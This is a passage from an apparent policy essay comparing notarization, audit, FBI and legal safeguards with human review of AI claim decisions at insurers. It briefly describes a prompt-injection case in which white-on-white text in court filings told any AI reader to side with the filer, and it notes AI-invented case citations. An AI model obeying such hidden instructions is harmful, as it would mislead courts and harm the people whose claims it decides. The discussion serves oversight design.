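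These checks replace the signer handing the notary her license. Software may notice a forged security feature that a notary would miss, but the notary can no longer hold the card or see the signer's face in person. A notary who identifies the signer from personal knowledge doesn't need the software, so a fake video of the signer would only have to fool the notary.

Next, the notary must be reasonably able to confirm that the notary and the signer have the same document. In an office they share one deed, but on video each may have a separate file. The usual solution is an electronic signature tied to the file so that later changes can be detected.

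Notarizing a paper deed by video is more awkward. Under the optional rules of 2021, the widow signs the deed on camera, along with a declaration under penalty of perjury that it is the document the notary dealt with. She must send both to the notary within three days. The notary completes the certificate when they arrive, but the notarization counts from the day she signed. The notary can't see the deed while it is in the post, and so has to rely on the declaration and the recording.

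The signer and the notary must be able to see and hear each other in real time, so the signer cannot send a video of herself signing. The commission's comments explain that a live conversation lets the notary judge whether she is competent and acting voluntarily, as an in-person meeting would.

But a laptop camera shows only part of a room. The widow's son might be standing behind the screen, having told her that morning that she must sell. In an office, the notary could ask him to wait outside and watch him leave. On video, the notary can ask whether she is alone, but has to trust her answer. Even if she turned the camera to show the rest of the room, her son could move out of view. The model law does not require the notary to ask whether she is alone or to have her turn the camera. Meeting in person would not expose every threat either, since the son could have threatened her in the car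 on the way there.

The notary, or someone acting for the notary, must record the session and keep the recording for at least ten years unless the state sets a different period. A court can then watch what happened, whereas in an ordinary notarization it often has only the certificate and the memories of the people who were there. But the recording shows only what the notary could see, so it won't show the son either.

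Finally, the certificate must show that the notary worked remotely. The standard sentence is "This notarial act involved the use of communication technology." A buyer who reads it knows to ask for the recording, but cannot tell from it whether the notary identified the widow through two software checks or already knew her.

### The case for video

Supporters compare video notarization with actual in-person practice, which is often poor. In a letter urging New York's governor to back online notarization with proper rules, the New York City Bar Association (2021) cited a 1989 survey of 220 notaries in 22 New York cities. More than 80% had failed to confirm the signer's identity when taking an acknowledgment. In a later test, notaries missed nearly 30% of impostors even when they inspected identity documents in person.

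New York's experience with paper deeds supports the comparison. In 2018 a New York City grand jury investigated deed fraud, in which criminals transfer other people's property to themselves or to buyers. According to the National Notary Association (2019), the grand jury found that a faulty notarization was essential to virtually every fraudulent transfer it heard about. The New York County Lawyers Association counts more than 3,350 deed fraud complaints in the city between July 2014 and February 2022, before the state's permanent law on online notarization took effect.

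The recording is probably the greatest improvement. GMAC's notaries could falsely certify that Jeffrey Stephan had appeared and sworn an oath because nobody expected any other record of the meeting. If they had been required to record each meeting, they would have had to film him taking the oath or explain why there was no recording.

A recording deters fraud only if somebody might watch it. Notaries do not routinely send recordings to the buyer or the county office that files the deed, so most recordings may matter only once there is a dispute.

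### Objections from lawyers and record offices

The New York City Bar Association conditionally supported the bill on the governor's desk, which left nearly all the safeguards to later regulations. The association warned of "disastrous consequences" for land titles if the state did not write them. It wanted identity proofing, recordings, notary training and protection for notaries' electronic signatures, among other things. The governor signed the bill in December 2021 with amendments planned. The association's *In Support of Regulations Promulgated by the New York Secretary of State* (2023) later backed the state's rules.

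One of its concerns was how an electronic deed would be filed with the county clerk or recorder, the official who keeps land records. Where these offices need paper, somebody has to print the deed, and the association wanted notaries to certify the printout as a true copy. Thirteen other states expressly allowed this in 2021. But the printout lacks the electronic protection that would reveal a change to the file, so the clerk also has to trust the notary's certificate that the copy is true.

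Clerks may also have little power to reject a suspicious deed. *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025), prepared for Virginia's legislature, explains that the state's clerks must record any document that appears to have the necessary information, signatures and notarization, even if it looks forged. Its recommendations include keeping online notarizations in digital form and letting clerks refuse documents with an invalid electronic seal.

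After complaints about criminals posing as sellers, Arizona legislators proposed a bill in January 2024 that would have ended online notarization for real estate. It stalled in committee after the industry lobbied against it. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which favours online notarization, says the complaints mostly concerned paper notarizations. It gives no figures, but fraud involving paper notarizations is common.

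### Impersonated sellers and stolen seals

The typical fraud targets a vacant lot with no mortgage. The criminal finds the owner's name in public land records, poses as the owner and offers the lot cheaply to a cash buyer. Jones and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 28% of title insurers had seen at least one attempt in 2023, and 19% had seen one in April 2024 alone.

The criminal then needs a notarized deed. The same survey covered how criminals had got past this requirement. The figures below, from the National Notary Association's *Counterfeit Credibility* (2024), show the share of respondents who found each method at least somewhat common.

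| Method | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Using fraudulent notary credentials | 43% |
| Using a real notary's credentials without permission | 31% |
| Fooling a notary with a fake identity document | 26% |
| Working with a dishonest notary | 22% |
| Passing the quiz and document check in an online notarization | 7% |

The two most common methods do not require anyone to appear before a notary. A criminal can copy a real notary's name, number and seal from a deed in an online land register, or take the details from a public database of notaries. A clerk who looks up the notary will find a valid commission. An employee of the association had his details copied this way, and they turned up on a document submitted to a California college.

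In a 2026 case, several notaries told investigators who contacted them that they had never notarized the vehicle title documents bearing their credentials. The alleged scheme involved nearly $2 million in auction purchases. According to the National Notary Association, it was discovered only because duplicate title applications appeared after a hailstorm.

A stolen seal would be less useful if clerks insisted on seeing a recording of each notarization. For the same reason, an insurer that names an outside witness in a refusal letter should give the customer a way to check with that witness.

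### A face on a loop

Fraud can also happen on video. In September 2024, Florida Title and Trust was handling the sale of a lot in Hallandale Beach and asked the supposed owner, "Margaret McCartney", for a video call. The call was the company's own check, not a notarization. The company's president, Lauren Albrecht, was already suspicious because the seller claimed to live in West Virginia but the tax bills went to the Bahamas.

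WSVN's *I don't think any property is safe* reported that the woman on the screen looked like the photographs on her license and passport. But when someone asked her to raise her right hand, she did nothing. Albrecht told NBC Miami she realised she was watching a video "playing on a loop". Local 10's *It shocked me* (2024) reported that the fraudster had used AI to make the video from a photograph of a missing woman. Albrecht worried that other companies would have accepted the video if the woman had claimed she couldn't hear them.

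This fake was crude, and a live deepfake that can raise its hand would be harder to catch. In April 2026, somebody used AI to impersonate the owner of a vacant lot in Maryland during an actual online notarization, in an attempted fraud worth about $100,000. Proof says in JBizNews' *An endless battle* that it stopped the transaction. Successful deepfakes are less likely to make the news because they may go unnoticed until the real owner discovers them.

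Companies are adding checks in response. Some fraudsters may pass the identity check as themselves and then let someone else take their place, so one platform now matches the signer's face repeatedly during the session (Jadhav, 2026, *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization*). An insurer would face the same problem if a qualified reviewer logged in and then let a cheaper colleague do the review.

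Notaries who use the software remain responsible for verifying signers' identities, as DLA Piper stresses in *RON technology does not replace notarial duties* (2022). The first lawsuit over an online notarization, *Fang v. Nexus Development Holdings*, also concerned identity fraud.

When a seller appears before a notary by video, it matters who chose the notary. The American Land Title Association's *Seller Impersonation Fraud in Real Estate* recommends a vetted online notary as a protection against false sellers, while Jones and colleagues list a seller's request for remote notarization as a warning sign. The association's *ALTA Wire Fraud Advisory* tells companies never to let the seller arrange the notary. An insurer that picks the witness to its own reviews would be in a similar position to the seller.

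### The trouble with personal questions

In most states, the signer has had to answer enough of a series of personal questions correctly, according to Husch Blackwell's *Remote online notarization and COVID-19*. Software might ask the widow which of four streets she once lived on. This method, called knowledge-based verification, depends on her being the only person who knows the answers. But a thief with a stolen credit file can look them up, and her son may already know them. She might also fail because she has forgotten an address from 1987.

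*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, says organisations "SHALL NOT" use these questions to verify identity, though they may use them as an extra check for signs of fraud. The guidelines are meant for federal agencies' online services and do not bind state notaries. The Uniform Law Commission's 2021 comments describe the questions as a common method of identity proofing. The Mortgage Bankers Association said a 2024 Virginia bill, which would add the questions, would raise the state's standards.

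NIST's guidelines also explain why removing the quiz leaves a gap. They distinguish between checking that a document is genuine and checking that it belongs to the person presenting it. Software that examines the widow's license checks only that it is genuine. If a thief presents her real license, the software will correctly find it genuine, and only the quiz or a comparison of faces can reveal the thief.

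NIST allows faces to be compared by a person over video or by software. But notaries are not especially good at comparing faces, and Virginia requires no training for them. Software may do better, though deepfakes are designed to defeat it.

For its highest level of assurance, NIST requires a trained agent to deal directly with the person at a site that the identity service controls, and to collect a fingerprint, face image or other biometric. The agent can appear on a screen from elsewhere, as long as the service controls the room and the equipment. The widow's laptop in her kitchen would not qualify. An insurer could meet this condition fairly easily, because its reviewers may already work in its offices, but the insurer would then control the room.

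### Is fraud more common online?

No published data appear to compare the rates of fraud in online and in-person notarizations. The survey's 7%, like its 43% for fraudulent credentials, is the share of respondents who found that method common, not the share of frauds that used it. Neither figure accounts for how many notarizations take place online, so the lower one doesn't show that online notarization is less prone to fraud.

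A count of frauds would be hard to interpret unless we also knew what share of all notarizations were online. Suppose 7 of every 100 fraudulent notarizations were online. If 5% of all notarizations were online, the fraud rate would be about 40% higher online than in person. If 20% were online, it would be about 70% lower. One provider reported more than 154,000 online notarizations in 2024, according to the American Land Title Association's *Digital Closings*. Calculating the online share would require totals from every provider and a count of in-person notarizations, which many notaries do not record centrally.

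Undetected fraud also makes the comparison harder. Recordings should make online fraud easier to prove, so a higher number of known online cases could partly reflect better evidence. Video is plausibly safer where notaries would otherwise skip identity checks, but nobody has shown that it is safer for notarization as a whole.

### Filming the insurer's reviewer

If the insurer adapted the procedure for the physiotherapy claim, an outside witness would join the employee by video, confirm her identity, and record her face and screen until she clicked.

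The witness would also need to confirm that the employee has the right version of the file, because an AI system may produce a new recommendation whenever somebody adds a document. If the employee reads the file at 10:14 and a note from the surgeon arrives at 10:17, the refusal that goes out at 10:19 may be based on a recommendation she never saw. The recording should therefore show which versions of the recommendation and the notes she had in front of her.

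Such a recording would be much better evidence than a log. It could show that she stayed at her desk, opened the surgeon's notes and stopped scrolling at page 12. If she later swore that she had read all 40 pages on screen that morning, an investigator could prove her wrong. If she had read all 40, the recording would protect her from a false accusation.

It would not show what happened out of view. A camera at a Polish job-centre adviser's desk would probably have missed the manager's instruction not to overrule the algorithm. The insurer's employee might have an instruction on her phone to approve more refusals, or a summary from another AI system on a second screen.

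The witness could use Albrecht's method and ask the employee to do something unexpected. Raising a hand on request would show that the video was not a loop. Asking how far the customer can walk would test whether the employee had taken in the notes, especially if she had to answer without looking back at them.

But two employees might each spend 20 minutes on the notes, answer the same questions and click "approve" to confirm the system's denial of the claim. One would have allowed the claim if the notes had described a more serious injury, while the other had decided to agree with the system before opening the file. Their recordings could look the same. The witness might ask them to explain their reasoning aloud, but the second employee could present the system's reasoning as her own.

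Filming every review would also create a large store of medical records and footage of employees at work. Notarial recordings raise similar privacy concerns, and Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026) removes these recordings from the state's public records law. The insurer could reduce the cost and the intrusion by recording a random sample of reviews. It should tell employees about the sampling but not which reviews it is recording, because they would probably read those files more carefully.

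## Records of review and who keeps them

A film of the insurer's employee reading the surgeon's notes is useless if nobody can find it when the customer sues, or if the insurer has cut ten minutes from it. The same is true of a log or a signed statement. Anyone who relies on a record of review needs to know whether it is complete, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it was true to begin with. Good technology exists for detecting alterations, but missing and false entries are harder to detect, as investigators found at an American audit firm and at the FBI.

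### The notary's journal

Many notaries keep a journal with one entry for each notarial act. The Uniform Law Commission's model law has an optional section that requires one. Each entry gives the date and time, the type of act and document, the person's name and address, how the notary identified them, and any fee. The notary must write the entry at the time of the act and keep the journal for ten years after the last entry.

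A paper journal must be a bound book with numbered pages, so that a missing page leaves a gap in the numbering. According to the commission's comments, a missing entry can also be evidence that the act never took place. If a criminal copies a notary's seal onto a forged deed, the notary can show that the journal has no entry for that deed. But this only works if the notary records every act.

The commission also suggests that states could require the signer to sign the notary's journal, as California does. Under that rule, Jeffrey Stephan's staff at GMAC could not have dealt with the notaries for him.

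States differ on whether notaries must keep a journal. The Maine Legislature's *§1920. Journal* requires one for electronic and remote notarizations but makes it optional for paper ones, the kind at issue in the foreclosure cases. Washington State exempts lawyers who already document the act in another way as part of their professional practice.

### How hashes and signatures protect a log

The insurer's log has no pages to number, but software can protect it with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. As far as anyone knows, it is practically impossible to construct a second file with the same code.

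Suppose the log has three entries for the physiotherapy claim. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | What the software hashes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14, employee opened the claim | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:17, new note from the surgeon arrived | Entry 2 and code 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:19, employee approved the refusal | Entry 3 and code b940 | 2fd8 |

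After the first entry, each code depends on the one before it:

code 3 = hash(entry 3 + code 2)

The insurer might later want to hide that the surgeon's note arrived before the refusal. If it changes the time in the second entry from 10:17 to 10:21, that entry no longer matches its code. If it then corrects the code, the third entry's code no longer matches. An inspector who recalculates the codes will find the mismatch.

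However, the insurer controls the log, so it could recalculate every code in a fraction of a second. To rule this out, the insurer has to give a recent code to someone else. If it sends 2fd8 to a regulator that evening and rewrites the log the next day, the new version will end in a different code.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the record. The signer has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. Her software hashes the record and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can then use the public key to check that her private key produced the signature and that the record has not changed since.

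A digital signature does not show who used the key. The Texas lawyer who let his colleagues put his electronic signature on court documents could have let them use a private key too. The signature also does not prove when the record was signed, because the owner of a computer can change its clock. An outside time-stamping service can fix this by signing the record's hash together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then.

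| What the insurer might do | Would a hashed and signed log reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Change one old entry | Yes |
| Change an entry and recalculate all the codes | Only if an outsider holds an earlier code |
| Delete the most recent entries | Only if an outsider holds a code that covers them |
| Leave a decision out of the log | No, but a comparison with the refusal letters might |
| Log a review that never happened | No |

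If the employee writes "I read the surgeon's notes" without having opened them, the hash and the signature will still preserve her false statement. They prove only that someone with her key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A reader who sees the word "verified" beside it may easily assume that the statement is true.

### BF Borgers and the copied workpapers

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors. They must keep workpapers, which document what they checked and who reviewed their work. In May 2024 the SEC, the American markets regulator, charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings (SEC, 2024). Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients made filings that relied on the firm's work, and at least 75% of those filings included audits or reviews that did not meet professional standards.

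According to the SEC, Borgers had his staff copy the workpapers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and present the copies as new. The workpapers regularly described planning meetings about the client's business and risks that had never happened. They also falsely recorded approval by Borgers and a second reviewer. An audit firm may not issue its report without that second review. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*, a law firm's summary, adds that a single employee used several usernames to sign off on all the workpapers within seconds.

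A tamper-evident system would have accepted all these papers, because they were false from the start and nobody needed to change them afterwards. They probably also looked complete, since somebody had written them for an earlier audit.

An inspector could detect this careless forgery because the papers matched the previous year's, and three people are unlikely to finish reviewing the same audit within seconds of each other. An inspector at the insurer could look for identical reasons in hundreds of refusals, or for a reviewer and a supervisor who always approve claims at the same moment. But a more careful forger would space out the approvals, and an AI system can easily write a different reason for each claim, so checks for copied text will catch fewer false records than they used to.

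BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million. Both accepted a permanent ban on practising as accountants before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

### The FBI's Woods files

When the FBI wants to search or wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist, it generally applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The suspect is not represented there and usually has no chance to challenge the order later, so the judge depends on the FBI's account of the facts. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which require the agent on the case to keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every fact in the application. A supervisor then reviews the file, and the agent and supervisor both sign a form confirming that every fact has support.

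The supervisor's task closely resembles that of the insurer's reviewer, so it is worth knowing how often the signed forms were right.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) examined 29 applications from eight field offices. For four, the FBI could not find the original Woods file, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all 25 remaining applications, averaging about 20 each, with about 65 in the worst. They tested only whether the file supported the application, so some facts might have had support elsewhere.

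The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that FBI and department lawyers looked for that support and found it for 209 statements whose files had lacked adequate documents. But they also had to tell the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications.

Most of these errors were minor. The department thought only four could have influenced the court, and concluded that none had undermined its decisions. Of the others, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typing errors, but 93 departed from the source document in some other way. One error the department classed as minor was in an application stating that the suspect had returned from the country that worried investigators, when the country in the file was on a different continent.

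The FBI pointed out that the first 14 applications it rechecked contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged only 64, or 2.4%. This is a reasonable defence of the agents who gathered the facts, but a much weaker one of the supervisors, who had certified that every fact had support. On these figures, an average application contained about 190 facts and four or five errors. A supervisor who compared each fact with its document should have caught many of those errors.

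The auditors could not tell how carefully any supervisor had worked. Apart from the signature on the form, the files generally contained no evidence of the supervisor's review, such as comments to the agent or marks linking facts to documents. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended that supervisors leave better evidence than a signature. Two lawyers, Loring and Baptista (2026), see the same weakness in AI review. They note in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* that an approval record may not show what information the reviewer had or whether she evaluated it independently.

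The auditors' method would work at an insurer. An inspector could take a sample of refusals and check every factual statement in the reviewer's reasons against the medical file. Frequent errors would be strong evidence that the reviewer had not checked the file.

The FBI's internal checks were easier to pass because field offices learned in advance which applications FBI and Justice Department lawyers would examine, and could gather missing documents beforehand. The lawyers still found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. The department has since said it will stop giving notice of its own checks.

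One reform addressed a problem similar to Stephan's. Until July 2021, a manager at headquarters who typically had no detailed knowledge of the case certified to the court that an application was true. The agent who worked on the case now makes that certification.

### Files that went missing

After the 2020 memorandum, the FBI searched for the Woods files of more than 7,000 applications. The inspector general's auditors counted at least 183 that were missing or incomplete. FBI policy required agents to create the files but did not specify where to keep them or for how long. Field offices reported that some files had probably gone missing when agents moved to another office and others had probably been thrown away when the case closed.

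Some agents had also used a single file for a series of renewals. When the latest application no longer included a fact, they sometimes removed the document that supported it, which left the earlier application without evidence for that fact. A log that overwrites the AI system's old recommendation with a new one would cause the same problem for the insurer.

The FBI told its offices to rebuild the missing files. In November 2020 the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of them, but did not mention how many the FBI had needed to repair. An FBI official told the auditors that a rebuilt file counted as "accounted for". A rebuilt file can show that the facts in an application were correct, but not that anyone checked them before the judge approved the surveillance.

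### What doctors wrote and what they did

The FBI's auditors could only compare documents with other documents. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) checked emergency doctors' notes against observations of their work. Between 2016 and 2018, trained observers followed the doctors in two American teaching hospitals, made audio recordings and ticked off each step of every physical examination. The doctors knew they were being watched but thought the study was about how they spent their time. The results cover nine doctors, all licensed but still in specialist training, who each saw 20 patients.

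The relevant parts of the notes were a list of the body systems, such as the heart or the skin, that the doctor had asked about and a list of the systems the doctor had physically examined.

| Part of the note | Systems documented | Systems confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 1,961 | 755 | 38.5% |
| Physical examination | 1,429 | 760 | 53.2% |

The first figure partly reflects a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers treated as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that phrase, observation confirmed 54.2% of the systems the doctors had listed.

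Some examinations that the observers didn't confirm may still have taken place. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who may have missed things that a doctor would notice, and some contact with patients may have happened while no observer was there. The sample was also small and came from a single training programme, and three other doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. However, the researchers gave the doctors the benefit of the doubt when counting, and pairs of observers agreed on about 97% of what they saw in the examinations.

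Most of the unconfirmed entries were about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region. For the same patients, they could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors seem to have examined the parts relevant to the complaint and recorded many of the other examinations without doing them.

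Berdahl and colleagues could not establish why, but they point to two likely influences. American health insurance has tied doctors' pay to the contents of their notes since the 1990s, and the software can fill in standard text automatically. They propose that insurers stop rewarding long notes.

A law on AI review could easily create the same incentive. If it required reviewers to state that they had considered the patient's history, the surgeon's notes and the medical guidelines, the insurer's software could insert that sentence into every refusal. The records would look complete whether or not anyone had considered any of these. A better law would require a detail that varies from claim to claim, such as the finding that counted most strongly against refusal, although an AI system could supply that too.

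People often discover false records by checking a source outside them. *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, by the British public-sector practitioner Hopkins, describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and apparent signature of a real transcriber. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the originals. Reading the false transcripts more carefully would probably not have been enough to expose them.

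### What the screen shows and what the signature covers

A reviewer can also sign something other than what she saw. On 21 February 2025, employees of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved a transfer that looked routine but sent the money to hackers. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit used another company's software, Safe{Wallet}, to manage the transfer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the hackers altered that software so that the screen showed a legitimate transaction to the intended destination, while the actual transaction sent the money to the hackers. The employees signed on a separate hardware device. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they didn't check the full details on that device before signing.

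A digital signature covers the data that reaches the signing device, even if the screen shows something different. The signatures at Bybit were therefore technically valid, and a log of them would have contained genuine approvals by authorised people.

At an insurer, an ordinary software fault could have a similar effect. The employee's screen might still show Monday's recommendation to pay for six weeks of physiotherapy, while her click confirms Tuesday's recommendation to refuse. The AI system might also read something that she cannot see. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, which Hopkins also discusses, a man representing himself used white text on a white background to hide instructions in his court filings that told any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide. Similar text hidden in a medical file could change the system's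 recommendation without the employee knowing why.

European payment rules offer a partial solution. Since 2019, when a customer pays online, the bank has generally had to show the amount and the payee and create an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. A criminal who intercepts the approval of a €40 payment to a bookshop therefore cannot use it to send €4,000 to somebody else. The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering.

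This works well partly because a customer can check an amount and a name in a few seconds. It is harder to apply to an insurance claim with 40 pages of evidence, but the insurer's software could hash the refusal letter, the system's recommendation and every document it displayed, and include the hashes in the record that the employee signs. If the surgeon sent another note before the letter went out, the hashes would no longer match, and the software would prompt the employee to review the claim again.

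*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar rule for software written by AI. A test result applies only to the exact version tested, so a corrected version counts as a new item and needs its own result.

If this rule were so strict that correcting a customer's postcode cancelled the approval, employees would soon get used to approving claims a second time without looking. The insurer could exempt changes that cannot affect the decision, but it would have to define them in advance and log each one, or the exemption could hide one that does.

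### The corrected draft that nobody filed

A person can approve the wrong version of a document without any hacking. In 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal ordered a lawyer to explain a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. The lawyer answered on 10 July, and the court dealt with his response in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026). According to Hopkins, the lawyer told the court that he had found the invented decisions in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but that the uncorrected draft was filed.

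If this is accurate, the lawyer reviewed the draft and caught the errors, but his review made no difference. A statement that a person had checked the AI's work would have been true, but it would have misled anyone who assumed it applied to the document in court. Hopkins therefore wants organisations to tie each approval to a specific version. A filing system that accepted only the file whose hash the lawyer had approved would have rejected the old draft.

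The same record could help settle whether such an explanation is true. A lawyer can easily create a corrected draft after the court complains, but if an outside service had time-stamped the draft's hash before the filing, the court would know that the draft already existed then.

### Who should hold the record

The deployer, in this case the insurer, is the obvious keeper because it already has the files and medical records should not travel further than necessary. But it has a reason to alter or lose any record that suggests nobody reviewed the claim. The FBI's experience shows that an organisation can also lose records through disorganisation alone. Legal duties to keep records, such as Colorado's, give an inspector records to request but do not prevent the deployer from altering them first.

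The company that supplies the AI system could keep the log instead, which would make it harder for the insurer to edit. However, the insurer is that company's customer, and both want the system to appear well supervised. The same software would also produce both the screen and the log. At Bybit, the hackers had altered the supplier's software, and a log that copied its display would have repeated the false destination.

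A regulator has no commercial interest in the outcome. But if it collected every file from every insurer, it would hold more medical records than it could read, and criminals would want to steal them.

Notarial law gives the job of keeping records to somebody outside the transaction. Under the model law, the notary keeps the journal and may deposit it with the state or a state-approved repository. When a notary dies, whoever has the journal must hand it over, much as Italian cities collected the registers of dead notaries in the Middle Ages. An independent archive could do the same for records of AI review, though how it is funded would matter. BF Borgers was formally independent of the companies it audited, but they chose and paid it.

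It is probably best to divide the task. The insurer would keep the full records and, every evening, send the regulator the latest code from its log and the number of claims it had refused that day. The code reveals nothing about any patient's medical condition, and a year of daily codes from one insurer would take up fewer than 24,000 characters. If the insurer later rewrote its log, the codes would no longer match the regulator's copies. An inspector could also compare the number of refusals with the numbers of letters sent and reviews logged, which would help to expose missing entries.

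The insurer could also include the hash of the customer's review record in her refusal letter. She or her lawyer could later use it to check that the record the insurer produced in court was the one it had made at the time, without having to trust the insurer or the regulator.

A hash cannot restore a file that the insurer has lost, so the rules must also cover missing records. The commission's approach to notaries' journals is a sensible starting point. Applied here, it means that an inspector should presume no review took place if the insurer cannot produce a record, unless there is other evidence from the time. The insurer could still reconstruct the file, perhaps to help decide the customer's appeal, but should label it as a reconstruction and give the date it was made.

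## Whether penalties make signed statements true

Good records make a false statement easier to expose, but they don't stop the insurer's employee from signing one. A common remedy is to hold a named person accountable for the signature, in the belief that people check more carefully when they could lose money or their job over a mistake. Notaries have long been accountable in this way. Since 2023, some American judges have also required lawyers to certify that a person checked any text written by AI.

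### What a notary can lose

A notary needs the state's permission to act, called a commission, and the state can revoke it for dishonesty or neglect of duty. People who lose money because of a false certificate can sue the notary. Prosecutors can bring fraud charges in the worst cases, as they did against the president of DocX.

Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia also require notaries to have a bond, according to the *Free Notary Public Bond eBook* from BondExchange, a bond vendor. If a notary's misconduct harms somebody, the bonding company pays the victim up to a fixed limit, and the notary must then repay the company, according to BondExchange's *Notary Bond*. This design is sensible because the victim can recover something even if the notary has no savings, while the notary still owes the money.

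But bond limits are low. The impostor who tried to sell a vacant lot in Maryland by video sought about $100,000, and most bonds would cover only a small part of such a loss. The amounts below come from BondExchange, the National Notary Association's *What is a Notary bond?*, the Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Notary Public Surety Bond* (2024), the Illinois Secretary of State's *Section 176.340 Bond* and the Louisiana Secretary of State.

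| Place | Bond | Share of a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | $2,000 | 2% |
| Arizona | $5,000 | 5% |
| Texas | $10,000 | 10% |
| California | $15,000 | 15% |
| Illinois, for notaries who also work remotely or electronically | $30,000 | 30% |
| Louisiana | $50,000 | 50% |

Bonds are even less adequate for mass signing. Jeffrey Stephan signed about 400 documents a day at GMAC. If a single $10,000 bond had to cover one day's documents, it would provide about $25 for each.

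The victim can sue the notary for the rest, but a notary who earns an office salary may be unable to pay. And the threat of losing their commissions did not stop GMAC's notaries from certifying oaths that nobody had sworn.

### Judge Starr's certificate

Lawyers have more to lose than most notaries, because a court can fine them and a disciplinary body can end their careers. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, lists at least six invented decisions. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fake decisions.

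Shortly before that fine, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas ordered every lawyer appearing before him to attest either that AI had drafted no part of a filing, or that a human being had checked any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces the order. Casady (2023) reported in *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* that lawyers praised it as a reminder of duties they already had.

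Starr's wording is more precise than the sentence in the insurer's refusal letter because it specifies what the person must check the text against. But it allows one person to check and another to sign. In the standard form, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, the lawyer certifies that someone "will" check any AI-drafted language before filing it, which promises a review instead of reporting a completed one. The insurer's employee could sign a similar promise on her first day at work, and a customer who was refused two years later could not tell from it whether she had read the surgeon's notes.

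### Why the Fifth Circuit dropped its rule

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed its own certificate. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that all the text it produced had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human", according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024).

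eDiscovery Today's *No Generative AI Certification Rule for 5th Circuit* (2024) reports that comments on the Fifth Circuit's proposed certification rule were largely negative. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned that it could lead to side disputes about the certificates.

The redundancy argument relies on duties that apply to every filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a trial court filing already certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its claims have legal and factual support. Appeals courts have their own rules on accuracy. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit reminded lawyers of these duties in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* and added that "I used AI" would not excuse a breach. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision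 a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

The critics were right that the duty already existed. A separate certificate could still help if it made lawyers stop and think about what they were signing, but the results in one court that requires such certificates have not been encouraging.

### False certificates in North Carolina and Texas

Since June 2024 the federal court in western North Carolina has banned AI for legal research, except for tools built into the standard legal databases. It also requires lawyers to certify that a lawyer or paralegal has checked every statement and citation. Two lawyers, Fred DeVore and Rob Wilder, signed this certificate in a lawsuit against the state's university system. Their filings cited two cases that do not seem to exist and attributed quotations to real cases that do not contain them.

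Neither DeVore nor Wilder seems to have meant to lie. DeVore had pasted in several paragraphs from two respected lawyers who had offered to help. Wilder had copied quotations from a commercial research program, and later wrote, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." Their certificates were still false, according to the judge's order in Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge*.

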